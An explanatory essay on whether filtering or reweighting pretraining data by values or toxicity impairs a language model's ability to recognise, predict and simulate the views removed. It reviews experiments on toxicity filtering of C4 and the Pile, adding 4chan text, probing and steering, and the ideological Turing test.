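# Whether value-curated pretraining leaves language models unable to understand the views they were steered away from

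## What value-curated pretraining is, and what it means to understand a view

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Most of what the model can do comes from the text its developers train it on, and they have a good deal of choice about that text. In value-curated pretraining, they choose, weight or rewrite the text according to the values or framings it expresses, so that the ones they favour dominate. They may hope this will make the model less abusive or deceitful, or bring its outlook closer to that of its users.

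The worry is that a model trained on few texts by white nationalists, jihadists, or even just the other political party might behave well but be bad at explaining what those people think and predicting what they will say next. Content moderators and diplomats would notice this quickly, since much of their work is understanding opponents correctly.

### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages, and *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers choose data for each. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge and mostly static body of text. Midtraining continues this for a shorter time on selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations, preferences between answers, or rewards.

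In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. For post-training they used 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations contained less than one per cent as many tokens as the earlier text. Tice and colleagues cite this imbalance as a reason why tendencies from pretraining may be hard to overwrite later, though a token count alone doesn't measure how much each token changes the model.

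### Ways to curate, and what each leaves to read

Most kinds of curation change qᵢ, the probability that training draws document i from the corpus. Filtering sets qᵢ to zero for documents that a classifier or word list flags. Downweighting lowers qᵢ without reaching zero. Upsampling raises qᵢ for some documents and, because the token budget is fixed, slightly lowers it for the rest. Xu and colleagues treat filtering as a special case of reweighting, which is mathematically right, but the difference between zero and a small probability matters a lot for the present question. If the adherents of some view wrote one token in ten thousand of a ten-trillion-token corpus, they wrote a billion tokens. Downweighting their text to a tenth would still leave 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books.

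At this scale, developers usually set one weight for each domain (a source or a cluster of similar pages) rather than for each document. A developer who downweights a forum for its politics therefore also downweights its threads on car repair.

Filters can work document by document, and those that need little compute rely on surface features. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes pages containing any word from a list of bad words. For Dolma, an open corpus, a classifier flagged toxic text based on pairs of adjacent words. The model is still trained on whatever the filter missed, along with text that discusses the view without triggering the filter. How much of this discussion remains depends on the filter. A word list treats a slur in a racist's post the same as one quoted by a historian, so it can remove critics' writing along with that of adherents.

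Tice and colleagues used a broad filter of this kind. They wanted a model trained on little text about AI systems, so their blocklist removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents. They repeated documents that had passed the filter to keep the totals the same, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens out of 500 billion. For a separate model, they tried upsampling, in which they removed nothing and added synthetic stories, articles and papers about well-behaved AI, amounting to about 1% of the total. If that model understood misbehaving AI poorly, missing text could not be the explanation, because its training data still included everything an ordinary model is trained on.

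Recontextualisation keeps a document's subject but changes its stance, by rewriting harmful text so that it explains or criticises what the original promoted. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post written as a course project, proposes having an existing language model score each document from 0 to 100 for an undesirable trait, such as deceptiveness. Documents that score above a high threshold are removed, and the model rewrites those that fall between a lower threshold and the high one. The post includes sample code, but its author trained no model on the result. Rewriting at scale is feasible, since developers already do it to improve quality. *DataOrchestra* (2026) compares several such methods, including one that prompts a model to expand a page's key points and one that edits line by line. After a rewrite for values, the text still contains the view's claims, but they come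 from someone explaining or criticising the view. The order of the argument may survive, but the tone and the appeals to fellow believers probably won't.

Tagging changes the training data the least. It keeps each document whole and adds a label, so the model can learn that such text exists and that it belongs to a labeled category.

### A rule that measures documents against a target

None of the examples so far picks out a whole outlook on life. In September 2026 Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, proposed a rule that would. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A score on each gives a list of ten numbers, which is a point in a ten-dimensional space. The developer picks a target point, v*. Every candidate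 document x gets a point of its own, v(x), and the rule keeps x if

‖v(x) − v*‖ ≤ ε,

that is, if the document lies within a radius ε of the target. (Zhang and colleagues write "geometric proximity", and ordinary straight-line distance is the natural reading.) Documents that reinforce the unwanted orientation appear less often in training. The model then carries on with next-token prediction on what remains.

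Zhang and colleagues proposed this rule but didn't test it. Curated pretraining is the last and most expensive of their four methods for changing a model's values, and their experiments cover only the cheaper ones: prompts, step-by-step reasoning, and post-training in two forms. They tried these on ten values in each of two small models, twenty cases in all. In one case, the value of tradition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, every cheaper method had too little effect, so the rule assigned it to curated pretraining by default. Their validation table marks this case as a successful match, but that means the cheaper methods failed again on new data, not that curated pretraining worked.

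The rule leaves out several details needed to run it. Zhang and colleagues give no value for ε. Their method computes a point from a model's answers to 242 questions from the World Values Survey, with each answer adding to or subtracting from the scores, so it can't be applied directly to a web page. *VISA* (2026) offers a possible workaround, in which a language model rates chat replies on the same ten values, but it relies on notes in which people explained why they preferred one reply, and web pages don't come with such notes. The rule also doesn't specify what to do with pages that are neither near the target nor opposed to it, such as a plumbing manual.

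The rule is for continued pretraining, so the model has already been trained on an ordinary corpus before the curated text is added. The worry that it won't understand the opposed views is therefore weaker than for a model that was never trained on the opposed documents. The effect on understanding also depends heavily on whether v(x) measures the values a document endorses or the values it describes. The rule would keep a sociologist's account of an authoritarian movement under the first reading but might drop it under the second.

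### Four abilities, and two things that are not abilities

"Understanding a view" covers at least four abilities, and they can come apart.

Recognition is the ability to tell that a text expresses a given view or contains a given kind of harm. Researchers usually measure it as accuracy at sorting texts into classes, and a model can score well by relying on vocabulary alone.

Knowing what adherents believe and why they believe it requires more, because the reasons have to be the ones adherents would give themselves, which often differ from the ones their critics attribute to them.

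Simulation means producing or predicting what someone who holds the view would say or do. How successful it seems depends heavily on who judges it. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) had language models imitate a particular person's replies. Five strangers picked the imitations at least as often as the real replies, while seven acquaintances picked the real ones most often. The groups are tiny, but the same applies to political views, where an outsider may accept an imitation that members of the movement would reject.

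Judging how persuasive a text is for a given audience is another separate skill. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested it with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changed it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models were shown each reply separately and asked to predict whether it would change the poster's mind. Their agreement with the posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded to new material.

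Another human reader might also do badly at guessing what persuaded one stranger, so these scores aren't clear evidence that models are worse than people at the task. But because the scores start low, the right comparison for a value-curated model that judges persuasion poorly is a matching model trained without the curation.

All four differ from holding a view and from being willing to voice it. People disagree about what it would mean for a language model to hold a view. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a behavioural definition, under which a model has an ideology if it expresses fairly stable positions when asked repeatedly. The prompts told the models to answer as a voter, a legislator or a judge, so the estimates describe positions taken in a role. The positions can also shift easily. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that replacing one side's preferred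 terms with the other's reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative moved its stance in that direction.

Willingness to express a view is different from both understanding it and holding it. Post-training can teach an assistant to decline to write propaganda, but the assistant may still know how to write it. Researchers therefore can't infer anything about the four abilities from a refusal, and can infer little about what the model believes from a fluent rant.

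### The ideological Turing test

The ideological Turing test is a well-known way to test this kind of understanding in people. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2011), adapted it from Alan Turing's original test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Another economist, Paul Krugman, had claimed in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan doubted this and wanted to measure it. Passing his test means being able "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents".

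Caplan, a libertarian, proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on which one was not really a liberal. Krugman would then take the same test among five libertarians. Caplan added that a fair contest compares academics with academics, and people with others in their field.

One reader soon objected that parroting an opponent's argument falls short of understanding it, since understanding means grasping the premises on the opponent's own terms. An hour of hostile questions partly meets this objection, because someone who has only memorized the argument will run out of answers, but a single written statement does not. Another difficulty appeared within days, when a libertarian blogger tried to write as a liberal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) reports that more readers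 thought the attempt failed than thought it succeeded. They knew beforehand who was writing, which put them on their guard.

Brand, Brady and Stafford ran what they believe to be the first formal version of the test in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 on each side of veganism, Covid-19 vaccination and Brexit, and asked each for three arguments for their own position and three for the opposite one. Another 1,200 people rated the arguments without knowing who wrote them. An argument passed if people who held the position agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with arguments written by their own side. About 54% passed on vaccination, around 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

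Those figures are better evidence of how well people know an opponent's reasons than of how well they can simulate the opponent. Before the rating, Brand and colleagues changed third-person answers to the first person and cut the insults. For example, one participant wrote that opponents were idiots who expected to become magnetic, but raters saw only a first-person statement that the writer would become magnetic. The edit suited the study's purpose, but it removed the kind of slip that reveals an impostor. Raters also marked how much they agreed and never had to guess who was genuine. A study described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* is closer to Caplan's idea. In that study, 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for correctly sorting the real from the fake.

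Brand and colleagues predicted that people who often discuss a topic with the other side would understand its views better, but found no evidence of this. On veganism, those people did worse by the stricter standard of outright agreement. The finding doesn't transfer directly to a model whose developers removed one side's writing, because contact was self-reported and everyone in Britain grows up hearing from meat-eaters.

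### A polite pamphlet

These distinctions matter in hard cases, such as a pamphlet that calls for expelling a religious minority but contains no slurs. Its writer cites statistics, concedes a point or two to critics, and speaks warmly of neighbourliness and order.

A toxicity filter may well keep the pamphlet. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, give the usual definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and the pamphlet's author has carefully avoided all three on the surface. They also note, from earlier work, that toxicity filtering can reduce a model's ability to identify toxic text. A quality filter might keep the pamphlet too, because such filters respond to style. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed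 one popular classifier's decision for about 7% of them.

A filter for values should drop the pamphlet. On Schwartz's scales it would presumably score high on security and conformity and low on universalism, far from any target a developer is likely to choose. But ten scores are a coarse description of a text, so a mainstream newspaper column asking for stricter border checks could score similarly and be dropped too.

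A model trained on value-filtered text may recognise the pamphlet as extremist and summarise it correctly, since the claims are on the page. If a reader wrote to the author that the crime figures were wrong, the author might defend them, accuse the statistics office of lying, or say that crime was never the main point. Someone who has read a lot of this literature would have a fair idea which reply to expect. A model that knows the movement mostly through its critics might instead expect open hostility and a slur, both of which the author carefully avoids throughout the pamphlet. Whether the text would persuade a worried parent or only people who are already convinced is a separate question.

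If the model instead declines to write the author's reply, the refusal could mean that it doesn't understand the view, or only that it avoids expressing it. A researcher can test for understanding without requiring the model to write propaganda, either by showing it the real reply among several invented ones and asking which is genuine, or by measuring how much probability it gives each word of the real reply.

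### The worry as an argument

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* acknowledges that a model trained without deceptive language might get worse at detecting deception. The broader claim is that value-curated pretraining leaves models unable to understand the views it steers them away from. This claim rests on five premises.

1. Grasp of a view comes largely from adherent text, meaning text by people who hold the view. The thought is that adherents reveal things outsiders leave out, such as which arguments they are proud of and which they find embarrassing. This is more plausible for simulation than for recognition, where a few telltale words may be enough.

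2. Text by critics and reporters does not replace it. Critics quote selectively, and they tend to answer the weakest argument or the most shocking one. On the other hand, a good historian quotes at length and explains motives, and a large corpus holds many good historians. How well a filter tells describing from endorsing decides how many of them stay in.

3. Poor performance shows missing ability, not unwillingness. A model that produces a caricature of a nationalist may have nothing better to offer, or post-training may have taught it to keep its distance. Tests on the pretrained model before post-training help to separate the two, as do tests that ask for a choice between answers.

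4. Later training or material in the prompt does not repair the loss. If a few hundred examples in post-training brought the ability back, or three real pamphlets pasted into the prompt, then the curation would have caused an inconvenience and little more. The premise has to hold for the repairs that users and developers would actually attempt. A moderator can paste in pamphlets only after knowing which movement to look for.

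5. Curation as practised is heavy enough to matter. Ordinary quality filtering is very heavy. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the pipeline behind one well-known corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.1% of its original pool. That pipeline selects for quality and removes duplicates, and it doesn't aim at anyone's values, though it may thin out amateur political writing along the way. The share that counts here is how much of a particular view's adherent text disappears, and outsiders can seldom work that out. Wang and colleagues observed in 2023 that the developers of many prominent models either did not disclose how they built their pretraining data or described the techniques without giving reasons.

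## What removing toxic text does to a model's ability to recognise it

Toxic text gives the easiest test of the first premise, that a model's grasp of a view comes largely from text by people who hold it. Developers have filtered out abuse for years, test sets for recognising it exist, and several groups have trained otherwise similar models with and without it. Toxicity isn't a view, which limits how far the results apply to views. Still, if models that had read little abuse couldn't tell it from ordinary argument, that would be a solid first example of filtering leaving a model unable to understand what was removed.

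### Filtering C4 and the Pile

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4, a corpus of web pages, or of the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, code and research papers. Their copy of C4 kept the pages that the usual version drops for containing a listed bad word. To find toxic documents they used Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that annotators had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. It gives each document a score from 0 to 1, roughly the probability that a reader would call the text toxic.

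The team removed every document scoring above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They did this at five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. On C4, they also tried removing the cleanest documents instead, those scoring below 0.06.

They then tested whether each model could recognise toxic text, using three datasets. Social Bias Frames contains posts that imply offensive stereotypes. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, in which any hostility is subtle or implicit. DynaHate contains posts that people wrote over several rounds to fool a hate-speech classifier, and the experiment used rounds three and four. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance, in per cent, that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives a score of 50.

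Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a dataset's training examples before scoring it on that dataset, because fine-tuning suits models of this size better than prompting does. Every model therefore saw many labelled examples, up to 1.28 million counting repeats, regardless of what the filter had removed from its pretraining data. The scores measure what the models still lacked after this extensive fine-tuning.

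Here are the results for C4. The recognition column averages the percentage changes on all four tests. Toxic generation is how often a model, before any fine-tuning, continued a prompt with text that Perspective rated toxic.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | DynaHate round 4 | ToxiGen | Change in recognition | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.2 | 91.1 | – | – |
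| Toxicity above 0.95 | 97.7% | 83.4 | 91.3 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | 83.9 | 90.6 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | 82.8 | 90.5 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | 81.9 | 90.5 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | 75.6 | 90.2 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any listed bad word | 78.6% | 81.8 | 90.7 | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92.2% | 85.7 | 91.4 | +1.4% | +15.6% |

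As feared, recognition fell with stricter filtering, and it rose when the team removed the cleanest text instead. But the loss was small. Removing a quarter of C4 for toxicity would have reduced recognition by under 2%, and the model would have produced toxic text about a third less often.

Most of the damage came at the last step, when the threshold was lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, and nearly all of it was on DynaHate. With the strictest filter, the model ranked a harmless round-four post above a hateful one in 24% of pairs, up from 16%. People wrote those posts to defeat the usual cues, so a model plausibly needs broad experience of hateful writing to recognise them, while what it learns in fine-tuning could be enough for ToxiGen. But the same threshold on the Pile kept a similar share of the text and lowered the round-four score only from 84.1 to 81.3, with an average loss of 2.7%. The steep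 drop might therefore be peculiar to C4, or partly due to chance.

Longpre and colleagues could afford to run each experiment only once, so some of the differences could reflect chance. They report the unfiltered C4 model twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside a set of quality filters, and its two scores on Social Bias Frames are 91.2 and 93.1. That gap is larger than most of the effects in the table. The averages depend less on which baseline is used. With the baselines swapped, the strictest filter lowers the average score by 5.1% instead of 5.2%, and removing the cleanest text raises it by 1.5% instead of 1.4%. The losses also grow with each stricter threshold on both corpora, which is unlikely to be due to noise alone.

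### Less text, worse text or less toxic text

The filtered models trained for as long as the unfiltered one, which partly answers the objection that they would do worse at most things because they had less text to learn from. Longpre and colleagues list one training length for all the models, which works out at about 185 billion tokens. Filtering, which removed 39% of the corpus at its strictest, therefore reduced the variety of the text but not the amount of training.

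The paper's quality filters give better evidence that losing a lot of text does not by itself make a model worse at spotting abuse. These filters use a classifier that favours documents resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest one kept only 45.6% of C4, far less than any toxicity filter, yet recognition rose by 1.8%. On DynaHate round four, the score rose from 83.5 to 86.6. (One caption in the paper is worded the opposite way, but the paper's figures and text show a gain.) Similarly, in the Pile experiments, leaving out all the code and mathematics, 19% of the corpus, raised recognition by just 0.2%.

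It's harder to rule out that toxicity filters remove high-quality text. Documents with high toxicity scores tend to be longer than others, by a factor of 2.5 in C4, and the quality classifier rates them more highly. In the Pile, books have the most profanity and sexual content of any source and are also among the best written, so a strict toxicity filter also removes novels. When the books, which make up under 7% of the Pile, were left out, recognition of toxic text fell by 1.3%.

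If filtering did harm by removing good prose, it should have weakened other abilities too, and it did. Toxicity filtering on C4 lowered question-answering scores, including on science and medicine, by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.7% at 0.3. Removing the least toxic text raised them by 1.7%. At thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.5, filtering seems to have harmed abuse recognition about as much as it harmed question answering on average across all subjects, though the comparison is rough because the two were measured differently. Only the strictest filter did clearly more harm to recognition.

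Removing an equal amount of harmless text can help separate the explanations. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such a control for very small models, though it measured social bias rather than recognition. Deleting the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, reduced bias significantly and hurt general performance slightly. Deleting as many non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much but didn't reduce bias to the same degree. So the drop in performance came from the smaller corpus, and the effect on bias came from what the deleted sentences contained. Longpre and colleagues didn't run a matching control for recognition.

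Quality filtering may have succeeded partly because it raised the share of toxic text in the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied a similar quality filter to recent web pages and examined the sentences that mention named people. The filter removed 45% of these sentences but only about 31% of those that harm filters had flagged, so the toxic share of the remaining sentences rose by roughly a quarter. Something similar could have happened in the earlier experiment, where the model trained on the strictest quality-filtered text also produced 9.6% more toxic output. However, this is only a guess, because Longpre and colleagues saw little difference in toxicity between the documents their classifier rated high and low.

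### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided much of this problem by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained Olmo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restraint. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in five-point steps, with two training runs at each step. They set the maximum deliberately high so that they wouldn't miss the point where adding more became harmful.

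In the recognition test, each model received four worked examples, with no fine-tuning, and then answered yes or no to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan text in the training data grew. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with a fifth and 31.4% with a quarter.

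The alternative explanation for the filtering experiment's result doesn't apply here, because 4chan posts are not good prose and no clean text was removed. A smaller problem is that the 4chan posts were added to the C4 text, so models with more of them also trained on more tokens, ranging from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion. Li and colleagues controlled for this when measuring MMLU but not when measuring detection, so some of the improvement in detection could be due to extra training of any kind.

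Li and colleagues also looked inside the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that use only a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. If a probe can tell toxic texts from harmless ones, the network must encode the difference in a fairly accessible way. They fed 8,960 ToxiGen texts to the model trained with no 4chan data and the model trained with 25%. For each model, they fitted a separate probe to each of the 384 attention heads, small units that carry information between the words of a text, using four fifths of the texts and testing on the rest.

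The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 4chan data (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.0002). More interestingly, the 4chan model had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy. The researchers also listed, for each model, the 50 vocabulary items closest to the direction that the best probe had found. About six were toxic words in the model without 4chan and about eleven in the model with it. This is weaker evidence than the probe accuracies, because both lists contain many odd fragments and counting the toxic ones takes some judgement.

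More recent work suggests that the toxic text needn't be in its original form. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, about three times as many as Longpre and colleagues used. One model trained only on safe text. The others also got safety-focused material, either from the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it. This material included harmful pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Some versions also tagged harmful content with a special marker.

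Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text completed harmful prompts more readily than any other pretrained model. The earlier the extra material was introduced in training, the better probes could separate safe from unsafe web pages. The tags made the biggest difference, but versions that used only rewritten pages and refusals also improved slightly. At least for recognition, this counts against the second premise, that text by critics and reporters can't replace text by adherents. The evidence is confounded, however, because models that started on the added material earlier were also trained on more of it.

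### Why a rare concept might be a blurred one

Li and colleagues offer a mechanism for their result. On a common account, a neural network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and the more strongly a text expresses the concept, the further its activations lie in that direction. Because a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other and some have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

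To measure how badly one concept shares, Li and colleagues define its entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, as a vector of length one, then

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j.

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a concept at right angles to all the others, and 1 for a concept that lies along the same line as another. It uses the absolute value because opposite directions also lie along the same line, so changing one concept changes the other.

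Some entanglement is unavoidable. A result known as the Welch bound states that for N directions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M,

max Eᵢ ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1) M)].

The team tested this on a toy network with four dimensions. Its training text came from three Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and each chain contributed four features. With N = 12 features and M = 4 dimensions, the fraction is 8/44, about 0.18, and its square root is about 0.43. At least one pair of the twelve feature directions must overlap by that much or more, however the network arranges them.

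The trained networks did much worse than this theoretical best, with entanglement around 0.8 for features that had a normal share of the data. When the researchers made one chain rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As they gave the chain more data, its entanglement dropped sharply towards the level of the other features.

If toxicity is the rare feature, a network trained on little abusive text might represent it in nearly the same direction as something more common, such as informal speech. The network would then tend to mistake slang for abuse, and suppressing the abuse would damage the slang as well. Training on plenty of abusive examples could give toxicity a more distinct direction.

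Applying the toy model's result to a real model is reasoning by analogy. Outside such a controlled setting, it's hard to say how many features a network has, and for Olmo-1B the researchers report probe accuracy instead of entanglement. Probe accuracy should rise if the proposed mechanism is right, but it would also rise if the 4chan model had simply learned more toxic vocabulary.

The mechanism also implies that toxicity should be easier to suppress in a model trained on more of it. Li and colleagues tested this by steering the models, shifting the activations of the 30 most informative attention heads away from toxicity as each model generated text. Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 49.5 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the clean model scored 41.4. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3. Strong steering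 lowered the clean model's score to 19.8, but raised its loss, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, from 2.60 to 2.88. The 4chan model's loss under weak steering was 2.65.

The advantage was greatest at 10% 4chan and shrank beyond that. It also varied with the post-training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought the clean model to 38.9 and the 10% model to 27.5. Plain fine-tuning on example conversations left them nearly equal, at 39.3 and 37.6.

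These are the largest effects in the study, and they fit earlier advice from Longpre and colleagues that developers should protect a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and curb toxic output afterwards. (Other training methods go further and let a model learn from toxic text without learning to imitate it.) But how easily a model can be steered is a matter of control, and only indirect evidence of how well it understands what it is being steered away from.

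### How much later training repairs

In the filtering experiment, some of the loss in the models' ability to recognise toxic text remained after fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues found that the effect of the pretraining text's age also partly remained after fine-tuning. They pretrained four models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each on five tasks, such as identifying a Twitter user's political affiliation or the outlet that published a news story, using examples from known years.

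Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered the score by 0.4 points on average, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same period as the test. Each year of mismatch in the fine-tuning examples had a much larger effect, lowering the score by 2.8 points. The pretraining effect appeared in both directions. A 2019 model would be expected to struggle with questions about Covid-19, and the 2022 models also did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years.

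In the same experiment with 20-million-parameter models, pretraining age had almost no effect, 0.08 points a year. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use such subtle features. If so, bigger models could be more sensitive, rather than less, to what their pretraining text leaves out, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Builders of hate-speech detectors have tried adding toxic text rather than removing it, by giving a model extra pretraining on hateful forums. The best-known example is HateBERT, which is based on an older and much smaller language model called BERT. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) tested HateBERT on web pages with a wider range of harms than hate speech. It missed 71% of the harmful pages and had an F1 score of 0.39. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that were harmful with the share of harmful pages that the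 model found, and a perfect detector scores 1. After fine-tuning on labelled examples of the new categories, HateBERT scored 0.81. The best detector in the study scored 0.85, and about half of its lead came from reading longer passages.

So HateBERT's training on one kind of abuse didn't carry over to other kinds, and fine-tuning on ordinary labelled examples closed most of the gap. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that later training can't repair the loss. The evidence would be stronger if the figures isolated the effect of the hateful posts, but they compare HateBERT only with its fine-tuned version and with models of other designs.

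### Predicting abuse is harder than spotting it

An older study measured something closer to simulation than to recognition. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. This left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. (These thresholds don't line up with those of Longpre and colleagues, partly because this copy of C4 had already lost the pages with listed bad words.)

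Recognition again declined only modestly. A toxicity classifier built on the unfiltered model's internal representations had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one built on those of the most heavily filtered model, even though filtering had removed more than three quarters of the documents.

Filtering harmed prediction far more. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token that comes next, so a higher loss means worse prediction. For the most heavily filtered model, loss on the cleanest documents rose from 2.30 to 2.47, which is like dividing the probability of each correct token by 1.2. On documents that Perspective rated toxic, loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, which is like dividing that probability by 2.5.

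A general decline in quality can't explain the difference. Welbl and colleagues also trained an ordinary model less than a third the size of the filtered one. Its loss was slightly higher than the filtered model's on clean documents, at 2.55, but much lower on toxic documents, at 2.91. Even the mildest filter raised loss on toxic text to 3.16, while loss on the cleanest text barely changed, at 2.33.

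For toxic text, the first premise looks weak as a claim about recognition but much stronger as a claim about prediction. A model can learn to identify an abusive post from a few features, but predicting the post's next word requires familiarity with how people who write such posts use language. None of these models had been through post-training, so the higher loss isn't a learned refusal. It may still exaggerate how much understanding the models lost. If slurs are rare in a model's training text, the model is right to give them a low probability, and its predictions might adjust after a few pages by the same author.

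### What disappears along with the abuse

The 2021 study is better known for finding that filtering harmed the model's predictions more for text about some groups, or in some dialects, than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, it was worse at text about women. Among the ethnic groups in the test, filtering did the most damage to predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also did more damage for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model already struggled with African-American English, probably because the dialect made up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. Albert Xu, Pathak and colleagues reported a similar effect on African-American English that year in *Detoxifying Language Models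 Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*.

The classifiers are largely the cause. Words for minority groups often appear in abuse, so a toxicity classifier easily learns to rate text as toxic because it contains them. Welbl and colleagues found the word "gay" in 30.2% of the outputs from their most heavily filtered model that Perspective rated toxic. Human raters judged that most of the outputs with very high toxicity scores weren't toxic.

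These losses matter for value-curated pretraining because they affect people whose views nobody meant to remove. A filter meant to remove homophobic text can also remove some of the writing of gay people, and a model that has read less of both will understand the whole debate less well.

How far this happens with current filters is less clear. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran five harm filters over web pages from 2024 and counted the people named in the sentences each one removed. With every filter, either Western women or women from post-colonial backgrounds lost the largest share of mentions. But the amounts were often tiny. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed 0.13% of the mentions of Western women and 0.11% of those of Western men. A widely used list of bad words removed 4.2% and 2.3% respectively, and some of that difference came from pages about pornographic actors. The most frequent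 matches for a list designed to catch hate speech included "slave" and "married to", which historians and biographers can hardly avoid.

The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Of the sentences that one classifier flagged, a second flagged only 35.8%. The text a model never sees therefore depends on which filter its developers chose. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that many recent technical reports don't mention any filter for harm.

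All three classifiers tested removed under 1% of mentions. This bears on the fifth premise, that curation as practised is heavy enough to matter. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, even the mildest filter removed more, 2.3% of C4, and recognition fell by 0.7%, which is well within the noise. Developers who filter this lightly probably lose very little ability to recognise abuse.

### Tone and belief

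These experiments used only small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Larger ones might learn more from the few toxic documents a filter misses, or they might be more sensitive to what's missing, as the results on the age of text hint. The bigger limitation is that toxicity is mostly a matter of tone, so a toxicity filter can let a polite extremist pamphlet through. Even the most heavily filtered of these models may have been trained on many such pamphlets.

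That may be why ToxiGen scores barely moved. Its statements are the closest thing in these tests to such a pamphlet, and the filtered corpus probably still held plenty of similar writing. Alternatively, fine-tuning on machine-written examples may have taught the models to recognise machine-written style. Either way, the scores don't show how well a model would recognise such statements if the filter had also removed politely worded extremist writing.

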